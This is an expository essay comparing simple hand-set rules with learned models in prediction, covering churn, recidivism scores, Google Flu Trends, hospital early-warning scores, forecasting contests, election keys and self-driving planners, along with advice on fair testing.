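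A ceiling on accuracy also applies only to the facts on record. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, argue that nobody can know how predictable an outcome is, because someone may later record a better cue or measure an old one more accurately. Suppose the newspaper asked new subscribers whether they had joined to read a single article, and 80 of the 300 idle ones said yes. If 64 of those 80 cancel, along with 26 of the other 220, the mistakes in that group fall from 90 to 42. The ceiling then rises to about 86%, from the 81% that no model could exceed using the original facts.

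### Customers who may not come back

A shop without subscriptions can never be certain that a customer has left. Under the hiatus rule, customers count as active if they have bought something within a set period. In 2008 the marketing researchers Wübben and von Wangenheim tested the rule with the periods managers recommended, which were nine months at both an airline and a clothing firm.

The competing model was the Pareto/NBD model, which assumes that customers buy at random moments, each at their own average rate, until they stop for good. Buying rates and dropout rates both vary between customers, and the model fits a two-parameter distribution to each. It uses the date of a customer's last purchase and their number of purchases so far to calculate the probability that they are still active.

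*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) reports that the rule was wrong about 23% of the airline's customers and the model about 27%. At the clothing firm the figures were 17% and 25%, and at an online CD retailer the rule and the model had the same error rate. This is better evidence for hand-set rules than most, because experienced managers chose the period the rule uses and the researchers checked it on later purchases.

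Brighton and Gigerenzer (2015), in *The bias bias*, attribute the rule's smaller number of errors to its low variance. That can explain only part of the difference, because each firm's data covered at least 2,330 customers, and a model with four fitted parameters should vary little between samples of that size. The model's extra errors more likely come from wrong assumptions about how people buy.

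In a larger study, Artinger and colleagues (2018) tested the hiatus rule on 60 data sets about events that may or may not recur, including purchases, hospital stays and terrorist attacks. Katsikopoulos and colleagues report that it predicted more accurately than random forests and logistic regression. *Prediction with Smart Data*, the abstract of a talk about a library of 60 data sets, says only that the rule won "in many" of them. Giving the complex methods more variables did not improve them, and the abstract attributes the result more to the dominance of recency, the time since the last event, than to small samples. If recency carries nearly all the usable information, a complex model can improve little on a rule that uses only recency.

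### A shop where the rule lost

A tie between a rule and a model can also mean that both are missing something. *Timing Customer Reactivation Initiatives* (Holtrop and Wieringa, 2020) repeated the 2008 test at an online seller of greeting cards and gifts. It fitted the models to 76 weeks of purchases and checked them against the next 76. The firm's managers had already chosen a two-month hiatus rule because it "seemed 'good'", without looking at purchase data.

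| Method | Correct, standard settings | Correct, tuned on the test period |
|---|---|---|
| Hiatus rule | 66.8% (2 months) | 77.4% (13 months) |
| Pareto/NBD | 73.0% | 78.6% |
| Control chart | 86.3% | no tuning needed |

The published percentages imply that about 66% of the customers bought again, so the firm's rule did hardly better than calling everyone active. Tuning the period raised the rule's accuracy by more than ten percentage points, almost to the level of Pareto/NBD. The tuned rule is a learned model, however, and its score is inflated because Holtrop and Wieringa chose the 13-month period using the same customers on whom they tested it. Someone who saw only the results for the tuned rule and Pareto/NBD might have concluded that the highest achievable accuracy was a little under 80%.

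The control chart shows that it was higher. Factories use such charts to notice when a machine drifts out of its normal range. Holtrop and Wieringa applied the idea to the gaps between a customer's purchases and raised an alarm when the current gap exceeded

average gap + 4.9 × standard deviation of the gaps.

The chart estimates both quantities for each customer, relying partly on data from all customers when that customer has bought only a few times. A customer who buys every two weeks, give or take half a week, triggers an alarm after about four and a half weeks without a purchase. A customer who buys every 20 weeks, give or take five, triggers it after about 44 weeks. A two-month rule would flag the first customer too late and treat the second as lost between normal purchases.

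The chart therefore still uses the time since the last purchase, but with a different cut-off for each customer. A shop could write a crude version by hand, such as flagging anyone whose current gap is three times their usual one, but nobody in this test tried that. *Ticking Away the Moments*, by Platzer and Reutterer (2016), also argues that regular timing matters, especially for customers who used to buy very often but have not bought recently. Yet their model, which adds regular timing to Pareto/NBD, scored only 70.0% at the card shop, or 75.7% after tuning.

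Holtrop and Wieringa then ran a randomised trial with 16,790 customers. Over two months, 63.5% of customers bought something when the chart timed their reminder email, 61.6% when the two-month rule timed it, and 60.0% when they got no email. The chart's lead over the rule was just statistically significant (*p* = 0.049), but the rule's lead over no email was not. The firm declined to test the 13-month rule, so the trial shows only the benefit of replacing a poor hand-set rule with the chart. A good hand-set rule might have done about as well as the chart.

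Other comparisons had mixed results. *A generalised comparison of Pareto/NBD based forecasts* found that Pareto/NBD beat simple rules at identifying active customers, but its forecasts of when someone would next buy were too inaccurate to use. *Comparative Models in Customer Base Analysis* (Xie, 2020) found that, on three data sets, machine learning was better than a variant of Pareto/NBD at predicting who would become inactive but worse at predicting how often customers would buy. A shop with purchase records should test its own cut-off before trusting either kind of result.

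### Defendants who may be arrested again

COMPAS, the risk score that Eric Loomis could not inspect, has become the standard example of a complex predictor that a simple one can match. *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compared COMPAS with other models on the records of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida. About 45% were recorded as reoffending within two years, so predicting "no" for everyone is right 55% of the time. COMPAS was right about 65% of the time, and a logistic regression with two cues, age and number of previous convictions, was right about 67% of the time. Using seven cues or a more flexible classifier did not improve accuracy.

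Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, reached similar accuracy with a list that fits on a card. Their program, CORELS, searches for the list with the lowest sum of its error rate and a small penalty for each rule, and proves that no better list exists among the conditions it may use. For the Broward County data it produced this one:

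1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict a new arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no new arrest.

Both the list and the two-cue regression are learned models, so their results don't show that a judge could have written an equally good rule unaided. But such different methods agree, as the two-cue bail score and its 64-cue alternative did, which suggests that standard criminal records limit accuracy to somewhere under 70%. As at the card shop, a fact that nobody recorded could still raise that limit.

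The best-known reply concerns another part of Dressel and Farid's study, in which people recruited online read short descriptions of defendants and predicted about as well as COMPAS. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) found the same when they repeated the set-up, in which people learned after every case whether they had been right. Judges rarely get such feedback. Without it, people did worse than statistical models, particularly when the predicted crime was rare and they expected it too often. Models also did better than people when both had more information about each defendant. Much like Meehl's work, this reply supports formulas over unaided human judgement, but it doesn't challenge the finding that a two-cue regression matched COMPAS.

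Base rates also matter in the argument over fairness. Katsikopoulos and Canellas recount that the news organisation ProPublica found black defendants in Broward County far more likely than white ones to be wrongly judged likely to reoffend, and that Northpointe, which marketed COMPAS, disputed the analysis. Part of the disagreement comes from the arithmetic of base rates. Suppose there are two groups of 100 defendants, and 50 people in the first and 20 in the second are later arrested. In each group, a score flags 60% of the people who are later arrested, and 60% of the people it flags are later arrested. It then wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people in the first group who are not later arrested, or 40%, but only 8 of the 80 in the second, or 10%. A short, readable rule with the same two 60% rates would have the same problem, although a defendant could at least see which cue had counted against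 them.

### Children's lives six years on

The Fragile Families Challenge tested on a large scale whether more information and better methods would improve predictions. It used data from a study that has followed thousands of American families since the birth of a child around 2000. Researchers received 12,942 pieces of information about each child from birth to age nine and had to predict six outcomes at age 15. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), who ran the contest, compared 160 teams' entries with a four-variable regression in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. The regression used the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, plus a measure from age nine that was usually the same outcome or something close to it. The best entries were only slightly better than this regression.

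For school grades, the best *R²* on new cases was 0.19. The winning method's typical error was therefore only 10% smaller than that of predicting the average grade for every child (√(1 − 0.19) = 0.90).

To find out why, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 73 people from 40 of the families, choosing many children whose grades had been far above or below the best prediction. One boy, Charles, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 but reported 1.75. He was attending school online and had moved from the family dining room to the basement, where he often played video games. His grades recovered after his mother moved him back upstairs. In another family, a girl's father had died. Charles's move and the father's death both happened after the last data were recorded, so no method could have learned of them from the data. The interviews revealed missing facts that mattered for particular children,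 but no short list of questions that would have helped predict outcomes for many.

The *R²* of 0.19 is below the maximum possible, because the entries must have contained some learning error as well. The researchers had the grades of only 2,121 children to train on, far fewer than the number of variables. Nobody could measure the noise directly, because that would mean comparing children who gave the same 12,942 answers, and it is hard to imagine even two who did. Yan and Rahal point to newer work with administrative records and children's essays that is beginning to reach high accuracy. They also note that changing the question can change the noise. For example, it is easier to predict whether someone will have a child than when, and how they will vote in the next election than three elections from now.

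Better data may become available in the future, which gives someone choosing a predictor today a reason to collect different facts or to predict closer to the event. Checking on Charles halfway through the term would probably have helped more than thousands of answers from before he was ten.

### Choices in large experiments

Learned models have done much better at predicting what people choose in experiments. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected choices between pairs of gambles for nearly 10,000 different problems. They compared neural networks with theories that psychologists and economists had built by hand, such as prospect theory, in which losses weigh more than equal gains. Researchers fit a few numbers in these theories to data, so they are learned models too, but people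 chose their form. Networks constrained to follow such a theory predicted best when trained on a small part of the data. The least constrained networks overtook them when trained on all of it, as expected from the trade-off between bias and variance.

The experiment also removed much of what limited the other predictions. Participants knew the stakes and odds and chose at once, so no later event, such as a death in the family, could affect their choices. The networks predicted the share of people choosing each gamble, which is much less noisy than one person's choice. If 60% of people prefer a gamble, the irreducible squared error in predicting one person's choice is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. For the average of 16 people, it is 0.24/16 = 0.015. The same averaging helps a retailer predict total sales, but not decide which customers to email.

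In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) extend this approach to individual choices across many tasks. They fine-tuned a large language model on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. The resulting model, *Centaur*, predicted the choices of people whose data were not used in training better than the specialised psychological models did in nearly every experiment.

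Critics doubt that *Centaur* models human thinking. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test, whereas people manage about seven. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the task description with an instruction to always pick one particular letter. *Centaur* often went on choosing what people had chosen in the original task, which suggests that it was relying on patterns in the earlier answers. It still has a lead in predicting new participants in familiar kinds of experiment, but these findings are a reason to test it again before using it where the instructions or the limits on people's abilities are different.

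## How to test a rule against a learned model fairly

By the end of its first year, the online newspaper has outcomes for several thousand subscribers, so the staff can fit a model and compare it with the hand-set rule they have been using to choose whom to call. Such comparisons are often unintentionally biased towards one side, and six precautions prevent most of this bias.

1. Freeze the rule. The staff write down its cues, cut-offs and threshold before anyone looks at the test data. An editor who changes the definition of "idle" after seeing who cancelled has fitted the rule to the test.
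2. Split the cases by time and by person. The staff could train the model on people who joined by June and test both methods on people who joined from August, which leaves July for the last June subscribers to complete their first month. Anyone who joined twice belongs on one side only, since a flexible model may learn to recognise individuals.
3. Give both methods only what the staff knew on day eight, including errors in the records that somebody corrected later.
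4. Tune the rival properly, using training cases only. A carelessly tuned model makes a rule look good, and a carelessly built baseline makes a complex model look good.
5. Draw a learning curve. The staff fit the model to 50, 100, 200 and more training cases and plot its test error each time. The frozen rule is a flat line on the same chart. The point where the lines cross shows how many labels the model needs, and the slope at the right-hand end shows whether more labels would still help.
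6. Compare the difference in accuracy with its standard error.

The newspaper's calls change some outcomes, so the staff should test only on subscribers who got no call. The staff randomly left out one in ten of the subscribers the rule selected for a call, so each of those left out counts as ten in the test.

### Comparing the gap with its error

Suppose the test covers 1,000 subscribers. The rule and the model are both right or both wrong on 860 of them. Only the rule is right on 60, and only the model is right on 80, so the model's accuracy is 2 percentage points higher.

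Only the 140 disagreements carry information about which is better. Score each subscriber +1 if only the model is right, −1 if only the rule is right and 0 otherwise. The average score is 0.02, and its standard error is

√((0.14 − 0.02²) / 1,000) = 0.0118,

or about 1.2 percentage points. The gap is 1.7 standard errors, and a 95% interval for it runs from −0.3 to 4.3 points. If the two methods were equally accurate, a gap at least this large in one direction or the other would turn up about 9% of the time. The model is probably better, but the newspaper can't be confident of it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size, it would need about 2,700 test cases.

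The rule and the model are tested on the same people, so their accuracies are paired. With accuracies near 70%, treating them as if they came from separate groups would raise the standard error of the difference from 1.2 points to 2, and the newspaper would miss real differences.

The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. A thousand readings from 50 patients contain much less information than one reading from each of a thousand patients. The usual remedy is to resample whole patients at random, with replacement, several hundred times and see how much the gap varies from sample to sample.

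Even a real gap may be too small to matter. In the earlier newspaper example, each mistake cost either 10 or 40 euros. If the model makes fewer mistakes of both kinds, and 20 fewer in total per thousand subscribers, it saves between 200 and 800 euros. Maintaining the model might cost more than that.

### Google Flu Trends and last week's figure

In 2008 Google launched Flu Trends, which used search queries to estimate the share of visits to American doctors that were for flu-like illness. Its engineers chose 45 variables from 50 million queries and fitted a linear model to data from 2003 to 2007. In a test on data from 2007 and 2008, the estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

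The engineers had correctly split the data by time, but the test period resembled the training years. In 2009 swine flu broke out in the summer and the model missed it. Google expanded the model to about 160 variables, and it then overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. Google revised it twice more and closed it in 2015. Correlation was also a poor measure to rely on, because it ignores constant errors. Katsikopoulos and colleagues point out that predictions of 2, 3, 4 and 5 correlate perfectly with true values of 12, 13, 14 and 15.

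Researchers compared Flu Trends with a parameter-free rule that predicts this week's share will equal last week's. From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule's mean absolute error was 0.20 percentage points, against 0.38 for Flu Trends. The rule was closer in most weeks in each of the country's ten regions. A regression on last week's share, with two parameters that the researchers refitted every week, did about as well as the rule.

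The researchers proposed this rule after the failures of Flu Trends were public, so it was not fixed in advance. The rule has no parameters to adjust, so hindsight could have affected only the choice of rule. That choice mattered, because another natural rule, repeating the figure from the same time a year earlier, had an error of 0.73.

The data were a bigger problem because some doctors report late, and the CDC revises each week's figure for weeks afterwards. Kandula and Shaman (2019) objected in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* that earlier studies had used the final figures, which nobody had when the predictions were due. Katsikopoulos and colleagues reran their comparison on the figures as first published.

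| Mean absolute error, percentage points | Final figures | First-published figures |
|---|---|---|
| Last week's figure | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Two-number regression | about 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Google Flu Trends | 0.38 | 0.42 |

The rule still beat Flu Trends easily, but it now lost to the regression. In at least half of the weeks, the regression's error was 20% or more above the rule's, so the regression's lower average error must come from the weeks when the rule made large errors. All three errors may have risen partly because first-published figures are missing for several summers, when flu is rare and errors tend to be small.

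The comparison slightly favoured the rule because it did not measure the value of Flu Trends' earlier estimates. The CDC publishes each week's figure on the following Friday, so the rule's prediction for a week is available on the Friday of that week. The archived Flu Trends estimate dates from the Saturday, but Google updated it daily. A health official could get an early estimate from Flu Trends on Monday, while the rule would have had to reuse a figure from two weeks before.

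Flu Trends on its own was also a poor test of what search data can do. Kandula and Shaman fed its estimates into a random forest together with the official figures for the previous three weeks, which cut the mean squared error by 44% over four flu seasons. In the 2012–13 season, when Flu Trends was at its worst, the error fell from 5.75 to 0.62. Adding the corrected estimates to a standard time-series model also reduced the error of forecasts one to four weeks ahead, from 0.76 to 0.61. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* likewise found that adding Flu Trends to past flu levels lowered the mean absolute error by 16.0% to 52.7%, depending on the length of the training period. So searches did contain useful information, and Google's mistake was to leave the latest official figures out of its estimates.

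### Is simplicity or adaptability the advantage?

Castle (2021), in *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, accepts that the rule beat Flu Trends but argues that it won because it adapts quickly, and that a complex model can adapt too. If the weekly share varies around a fixed average, with independent noise of variance σ², there is no change to adapt to. A model that has learned the average then has an expected squared error of σ², while the rule's is 2σ² because last week's noise also enters its prediction.

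If the average then jumps by δ and nobody updates the model, the model's expected squared error rises to σ² + δ² and stays there. The rule makes one large error, and then its expected squared error returns to 2σ². From the second week on, the rule is better whenever the jump is larger than the typical noise (|δ| > σ). With noise of 0.2 points and a jump of 1 point, the expected squared errors are 1.04 for the model and 0.08 for the rule. A model that detected the jump and re-estimated the average could beat both.

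Castle adds that the rule cannot cope with exponential growth. If cases double every week, it predicts half the true number every time.

Two other commentaries question the purpose of the comparison. Moss, in *Commentary on “Transparent modeling of influenza incidence”*, considers one week's notice too short for planning an outbreak response, however accurate the prediction. Ben Taieb and Taylor, in *On big data models for infectious disease forecasting*, object that the paper tested only one time series and gave no probabilities, which hospitals need to decide how many spare beds to keep.

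Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, agreed that forecasts should indicate their uncertainty. They also tried a rule that takes account of the trend:

this week = last week + *a* × (last week − the week before).

Setting *a* to 1 repeats last week's change in full. Fitting *a* to data from 2004 to 2007 gave 0.44. Both versions reduced the mean absolute error only slightly. The paper also notes that a test on a later period or another region can include a shock like swine flu, which a random split cannot.

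### Warning scores on hospital wards

Hospitals offer a stricter test of rules because some calculate both hand-set and learned scores for the same patients. The Royal College of Physicians introduced the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) in 2012. *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)* describes how NEWS turns vital signs such as breathing rate, blood pressure and level of consciousness into a total between 0 and 20. A nurse can add it up by hand. An updated version, NEWS2, followed in 2017 and is now compulsory in English acute hospitals.

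Edelson, Churpek and colleagues compared six scores in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, using 362,926 stays at seven Yale New Haven Health hospitals between 2019 and 2023. The task was to predict which ward patients would die or move to intensive care within 24 hours, which happened during 4.6% of stays. Yale New Haven Health says it applied the scores without modification, so none gained an advantage from being refitted to its patients.

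To compare alarms fairly, the researchers set each score's threshold so that it caught about the same share of deteriorations as a NEWS total of 5 when each reading was counted separately. The last two columns show the results of using those thresholds over whole stays.

| Score | Type | AUROC | Stays flagged | Deteriorations caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART, version 5 | Learned | 0.895 | 73,761 | 13,989 |
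| NEWS2 | Point score | 0.831 | 107,208 | 13,719 |
| NEWS | Point score | 0.829 | 115,301 | 14,055 |
| Rothman Index | Proprietary AI | 0.828 | 76,287 | 11,805 |
| Epic Deterioration Index | Proprietary AI | 0.808 | 121,471 | 13,685 |
| MEWS, an older score | Point score | 0.757 | 131,572 | 13,792 |

NEWS beat the Epic Deterioration Index, which comes with the most widely used hospital record software in the United States, in all seven hospitals. eCART beat everything else in all seven. At these thresholds, eCART caught 66 fewer deteriorations than NEWS but flagged 41,540 fewer stays. At a higher threshold that matched the false-alarm rate of a NEWS total of 7, eCART caught 1,473 more deteriorations than NEWS and flagged 4,809 fewer stays.

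Patients who stay longer produce more readings, and those readings resemble one another. The researchers therefore drew one reading at random from each stay, calculated the AUROC, and repeated this 100 times. The 95% intervals for NEWS (0.824 to 0.835) and the Epic index (0.802 to 0.812) do not overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

Two of the researchers, Edelson and Churpek, declared royalties from a patent on eCART, and Edelson also declared a stake in AgileMD, the company behind it. These interests bear on both main results, since the Epic index competes with eCART. Their paper mentions three earlier studies at other hospitals, and the Epic index appeared to do better than NEWS in two of them. Those studies defined deterioration differently, so the ranking of NEWS and the Epic index is less certain than eCART's lead.

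The scores were not calculated from quite the same data either. Hospital computers had calculated the Epic and Rothman scores live, while the researchers calculated the other four afterwards from the records. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods for eCART on 162,335 stays. The AUROC was 0.817 when the score was calculated live and 0.825 when it was recalculated later, possibly because staff had corrected some values and backdated others. This difference of 0.008 is small compared with eCART's lead of 0.066 over NEWS, but less so compared with NEWS's lead of 0.021 over the Epic index.

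Staff could also see the Epic and Rothman scores. If an alarm led a doctor to treat a patient in time to avoid intensive care, the test would count that correct alarm as false. Results were similar in hospitals that did and didn't send alerts to nurses' phones, which is somewhat reassuring, but only a closed-loop test could measure the effect properly.

### Newer ward studies

In the larger 2025 study, Churpek and colleagues trained eCART on 901,491 admissions, using 97 cues, and then tested it on 205,946 new admissions at 21 other hospitals. Its AUROC was 0.828, against 0.767 for NEWS. Both figures are lower than at Yale, probably because this analysis used every reading instead of one per stay. AUROCs from different studies are therefore a poor guide to which score is better.

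An older version of eCART, a logistic regression from 2014, scored 0.768 on the same new admissions, practically the same as the hand-set NEWS, so learning from data gave it no advantage. The new version's boosted trees, its use of trends in each patient's readings and its more recent training data may all have contributed to its lead. A single hospital building its own model would have far fewer than 900,000 admissions to learn from, perhaps too few for the model to beat NEWS.

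The choice of outcome can also affect which model performs better. *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)* compared NEWS with a score for frail older patients. The geriatric score was clearly better at predicting all clinical events, with an AUROC of 0.796 against 0.732, but the two scores did not differ significantly when the researchers counted only life-threatening events.

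Better prediction doesn't guarantee better care. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* is the plan for a randomised trial in which hospitals adopt an AI warning system in stages. It describes the evidence that conventional scores improve patients' outcomes as limited and inconsistent. This weakness applies to NEWS too, however well it compares with the Epic index.

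### Leakage in civil war prediction

*Leakage* occurs when a model learns from information that would not be available when it makes a real prediction. Suppose the newspaper's record of complaints includes messages sent after day eight. Many of those come from people who are already trying to cancel, so a model trained on the record will give complaints a large weight. It will score very well in the test but predict poorly in use, because those messages don't exist on day eight.

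Leakage can help a hand-set rule too, if the rule uses the contaminated cue. But a flexible model usually gains more, because it can exploit a leak nobody knew about.

Several papers reported that methods such as random forests predicted the outbreak of civil war far better than logistic regression, and some claimed nearly perfect results. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, checked 12 papers in the field and found errors in four, the only four that had claimed complex models performed better. Once they accounted for the errors, the complex models were not substantively better than decades-old logistic regressions.

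The simple method in this comparison was again a learned model, but the case justifies suspicion of any very large win on a problem where earlier methods had struggled. Before believing such a result, someone should check when each value of the most influential cues was entered in the record.

### A neural network for aftershocks

A complex model can also look better than it is because nobody compared it with an obvious alternative. In 2018, researchers from Harvard and Google published a neural network in *Nature* that predicted where aftershocks would follow a large earthquake. According to Scientific American, they used more than 131,000 pairs of mainshocks and aftershocks and divided the area around each mainshock into cells 5 kilometres across. The network took the changes in stress at the centre of each cell and estimated the probability of an aftershock there. It did much better than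 the established method, and news media around the world reported it.

In *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction*, Mignan and Broccardo (2019) matched the performance of the 13,451-parameter network with a single artificial neuron, equivalent to a logistic regression, that had two parameters. *Nature* published their comment with a reply by Brendan Meade, one of the network's creators. Synced (2019) reports that the data scientist Rajiv Shah had already criticised the original work for careless modelling, and that the network's creators had responded by questioning his knowledge of earthquakes.

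The original abstract, reproduced in Harvard FAS Research Computing's *Deep learning of aftershock patterns*, already reported that any one of three measures of stress change explained more than 98% of the variation in the network's predictions. A seismologist who ranked the cells by one of these measures would have produced nearly the same map without fitting anything. The seismologist would still have had to know which measure to use, and the network's creators presented their result partly as a way of finding out which physical quantities matter. That is a reasonable use for a network, but it doesn't show that the forecast requires 13,451 parameters.

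*Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (2026) avoided this mistake by improving its own baseline. It tested a network that predicts how many earthquakes each cell of a map will have in a week. The network beat a linear model at first, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers gave the linear model a separate constant for each cell to reflect how active that place usually is. The paper cites similar results from Central Asia, where six network designs performed almost equally well and a good record of each cell's past activity mattered more than the design.

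### From simple methods to learned ones in forecasting contests

Forecasting researchers have the longest history of open contests between simple and complex methods. In 1979 Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon compared methods on 111 time series and found that the simple ones predicted better. Most published commenters on the paper did not believe the result. Makridakis responded with competitions in which critics could enter their own methods. Simple methods again did well in the third, M3, published in 2000. Such contests enforce several of the precautions automatically, because entrants must submit their forecasts without seeing the outcomes.

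Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong reviewed the wider literature in 2015. According to Katsikopoulos and colleagues, they found 97 numerical comparisons, in which complex methods had 27% more error on average than simple ones. Green and Armstrong counted a method as simple if decision-makers could easily understand it, so a fitted model could qualify. The review is therefore better evidence for transparent methods than for hand-set ones. It also predates most of the progress in learned forecasting.

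The M4 forecasting competition, which compared 61 methods on 100,000 time series, was the turning point. Slawek Smyl won with a hybrid of a neural network and exponential smoothing, an old method that predicts from a weighted average of past values, giving recent ones the most weight. Katsikopoulos and colleagues cite M4 as further support for simple methods, while Castle cites Smyl's victory as proof that very complex models can win. Both have a point, because the winning entry was complex but built on a simple method.

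Ben Taieb and Taylor explain that the top entries in M4 trained one model on many series at once, whereas the classical approach fits a separate model to each series. A shop with three years of monthly sales for one product has 36 data points, too few to fit more than a handful of parameters reliably. With 1,000 products, it has 36,000 data points, and a model trained on all of them can learn shared patterns, such as a rise before Christmas. In the next competition, M5, which used Walmart sales data, the winning entry relied on gradient boosting. Pretrained forecasters go further by learning from series unrelated to the user's own.

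The results of the early and later contests are consistent. Simple methods won when each series was modelled separately, and learned models won when they could also learn from thousands of other series. A newspaper with one short series of daily sign-ups is still closer to the first situation, unless it uses a pretrained forecaster.

The result of a test also depends on how stable the predicted quantity is. Katsikopoulos and colleagues cite William Sherden's 1998 review of economic forecasts, in which economists were more accurate than simple rules for stable quantities such as government spending but less accurate for volatile ones such as interest rates. The two were about equally accurate for economic growth.

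### Lichtman's election keys

People can also trust a simple rule too much because it has passed a small test. Allan Lichtman fixed his 13 keys to the White House before the 1984 election, so he did not fit the rule to the elections that later tested it. Katsikopoulos and colleagues credited it with getting every election right from then until 2016, when it favoured Donald Trump although polls and statistical models favoured Hillary Clinton. In 2024 the keys favoured Kamala Harris, and Trump won.

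Nine correct election predictions in a row are not strong evidence for a forecasting method. A method that is right 72% of the time has a 5% chance of such a run, since 0.72⁹ is about 0.05. Many people publish election forecasts, and the public hears mostly about those who have been right so far. If 500 people predicted nine elections by tossing coins, at least one of them would probably get all nine right.

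Some of the elections were also easy to predict. Ronald Reagan won 49 states in 1984, and hardly any sensible method would have missed that. A fairer test would compare the keys with a simple rival, such as picking the leader in the final polls, and count only the elections where the two disagree, but there have been very few of those. The 2016 result alone could not discredit the statistical models either, because candidates given a 70% chance of winning should lose three times in ten.

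The record also depends on what counts as a correct prediction. The keys favoured Al Gore in 2000, when he won only the popular vote, and Trump in 2016, when he won the presidency without it. Both count as successes only if the definition of winning changes between the two elections. Some of the keys also require judgement, such as whether a candidate is charismatic, so the answers can vary even when the list of questions is fixed.

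The keys were right in 10 of the 11 elections from 1984 to 2024, if 2000 counts as a success. That record is compatible with a true accuracy of anything from 59% to nearly 100%, so neither the earlier run of successes nor the miss in 2024 shows whether the rule is good. A researcher would need about 40 elections, or 160 years, to have an 80% chance of telling a rule that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 75% of the time.

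## Rules that act: the case of driving planners

The *planner* is the part of a self-driving system that decides where the car should go over the next few seconds. Its mistakes affect every later decision because they change where the car is, whereas a wrong election forecast doesn't affect the election. So errors that hardly matter in a prediction can add up when a planner acts on them.

Suppose a learned planner imitates human drivers but steers 2 cm too far to the right every half-second. An *open-loop* test compares each plan with what the human driver did next and then returns the car to the recorded path, so the error is always 2 cm. In a *closed-loop* test, the car follows the planner's steering and each new plan starts from where the car ends up, so the errors accumulate. Each new error can also be larger than the last, because people rarely drift out of their lane and the recordings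 contain few examples of how to get back. If every half-second adds 2 cm plus a tenth of the existing offset, the car is 3.3 metres off course after 15 seconds, about the width of a lane.

A crude rule might add 5 cm of error every half-second but also remove half of any existing offset. It would do worse than the imitator in the open-loop test but far better in the closed-loop one, because its offset would never exceed 10 cm.

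*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) found this conflict on nuPlan, a simulator that recreates 15-second scenes from 1,300 hours of real driving. nuPlan gives the planner a detailed map and the positions of other road users, so it tests driving decisions, not perception. In closed-loop runs, the other vehicles either replay their recorded movements or react to the planner's car according to a rule called the Intelligent Driver Model.

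### The Intelligent Driver Model

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published in 2000, is a hand-set rule for following the car ahead. It sets the acceleration to

*a* × [1 − (*v*/*v*₀)^δ − (*s*\*/*s*)²],

where *s*\* is the gap the driver would like to have:

*s*\* = *s*₀ + *v* × *T* + *v* × Δ*v* / (2√(*a* × *b*)).

The values below are the ones in *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, by the same team.

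| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *v* | Current speed | measured |
| *s* | Gap to the car ahead | measured |
| Δ*v* | Own speed minus the speed of the car ahead | measured |
| *v*₀ | Desired speed | the speed limit |
| *s*₀ | Desired gap when standing still | 1 m |
| *T* | Desired time gap to the car ahead | 1.5 s |
| *a* | Maximum acceleration | 1 m/s² |
| *b* | Maximum braking | 3 m/s² |
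| δ | How abruptly acceleration fades near the desired speed | 4 |

For example, a car is travelling at 10 m/s where the limit is 15 m/s, 20 metres behind a car travelling at 8 m/s. The desired gap is 1 + 15 + 20/(2√3) = 21.8 metres, slightly more than the actual gap. The acceleration is 1 − 0.198 − 1.185 = −0.38 m/s², so the car brakes gently. If the gap were 40 metres, the last term would shrink to 0.296 and the car would speed up at 0.51 m/s².

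The formula controls only speed. The IDM planner steers by following the centre line of a lane, which it finds by searching the map for a route. It treats a red light as a stationary obstacle and never changes lanes to overtake.

### How PDM-Closed chooses a path

A single target speed made IDM too aggressive in some scenes and too slow in others. Dauner and colleagues therefore built PDM-Closed (PDM stands for Predictive Driver Model), which tries several versions of the rule before each move:

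1. It finds a route on the map and takes the centre line of its lanes.
2. It assumes that all other road users will keep their current speed and direction.
3. It generates 15 candidate paths by running IDM at five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the limit, along the centre line and one metre to either side.
4. It simulates four seconds of each candidate, including how accurately the car would follow the path.
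5. It scores the candidates and picks the best. If even that one would lead to a collision within two seconds, the car makes an emergency stop.

Each candidate's score is a weighted average of progress (weight 5), keeping a safe time from collision (5) and comfort (2), multiplied by a half or by zero for serious faults. A candidate that would hit a moving car or leave the road scores zero. Suppose two candidates are comfortable and have no serious faults. The faster one makes the most progress but comes too close to the car ahead, so it scores (5 + 0 + 2)/12 = 0.58. The slower one makes 80% as much progress at a safe distance, so it wins with (4 + 5 + 2)/12 = 0.92.

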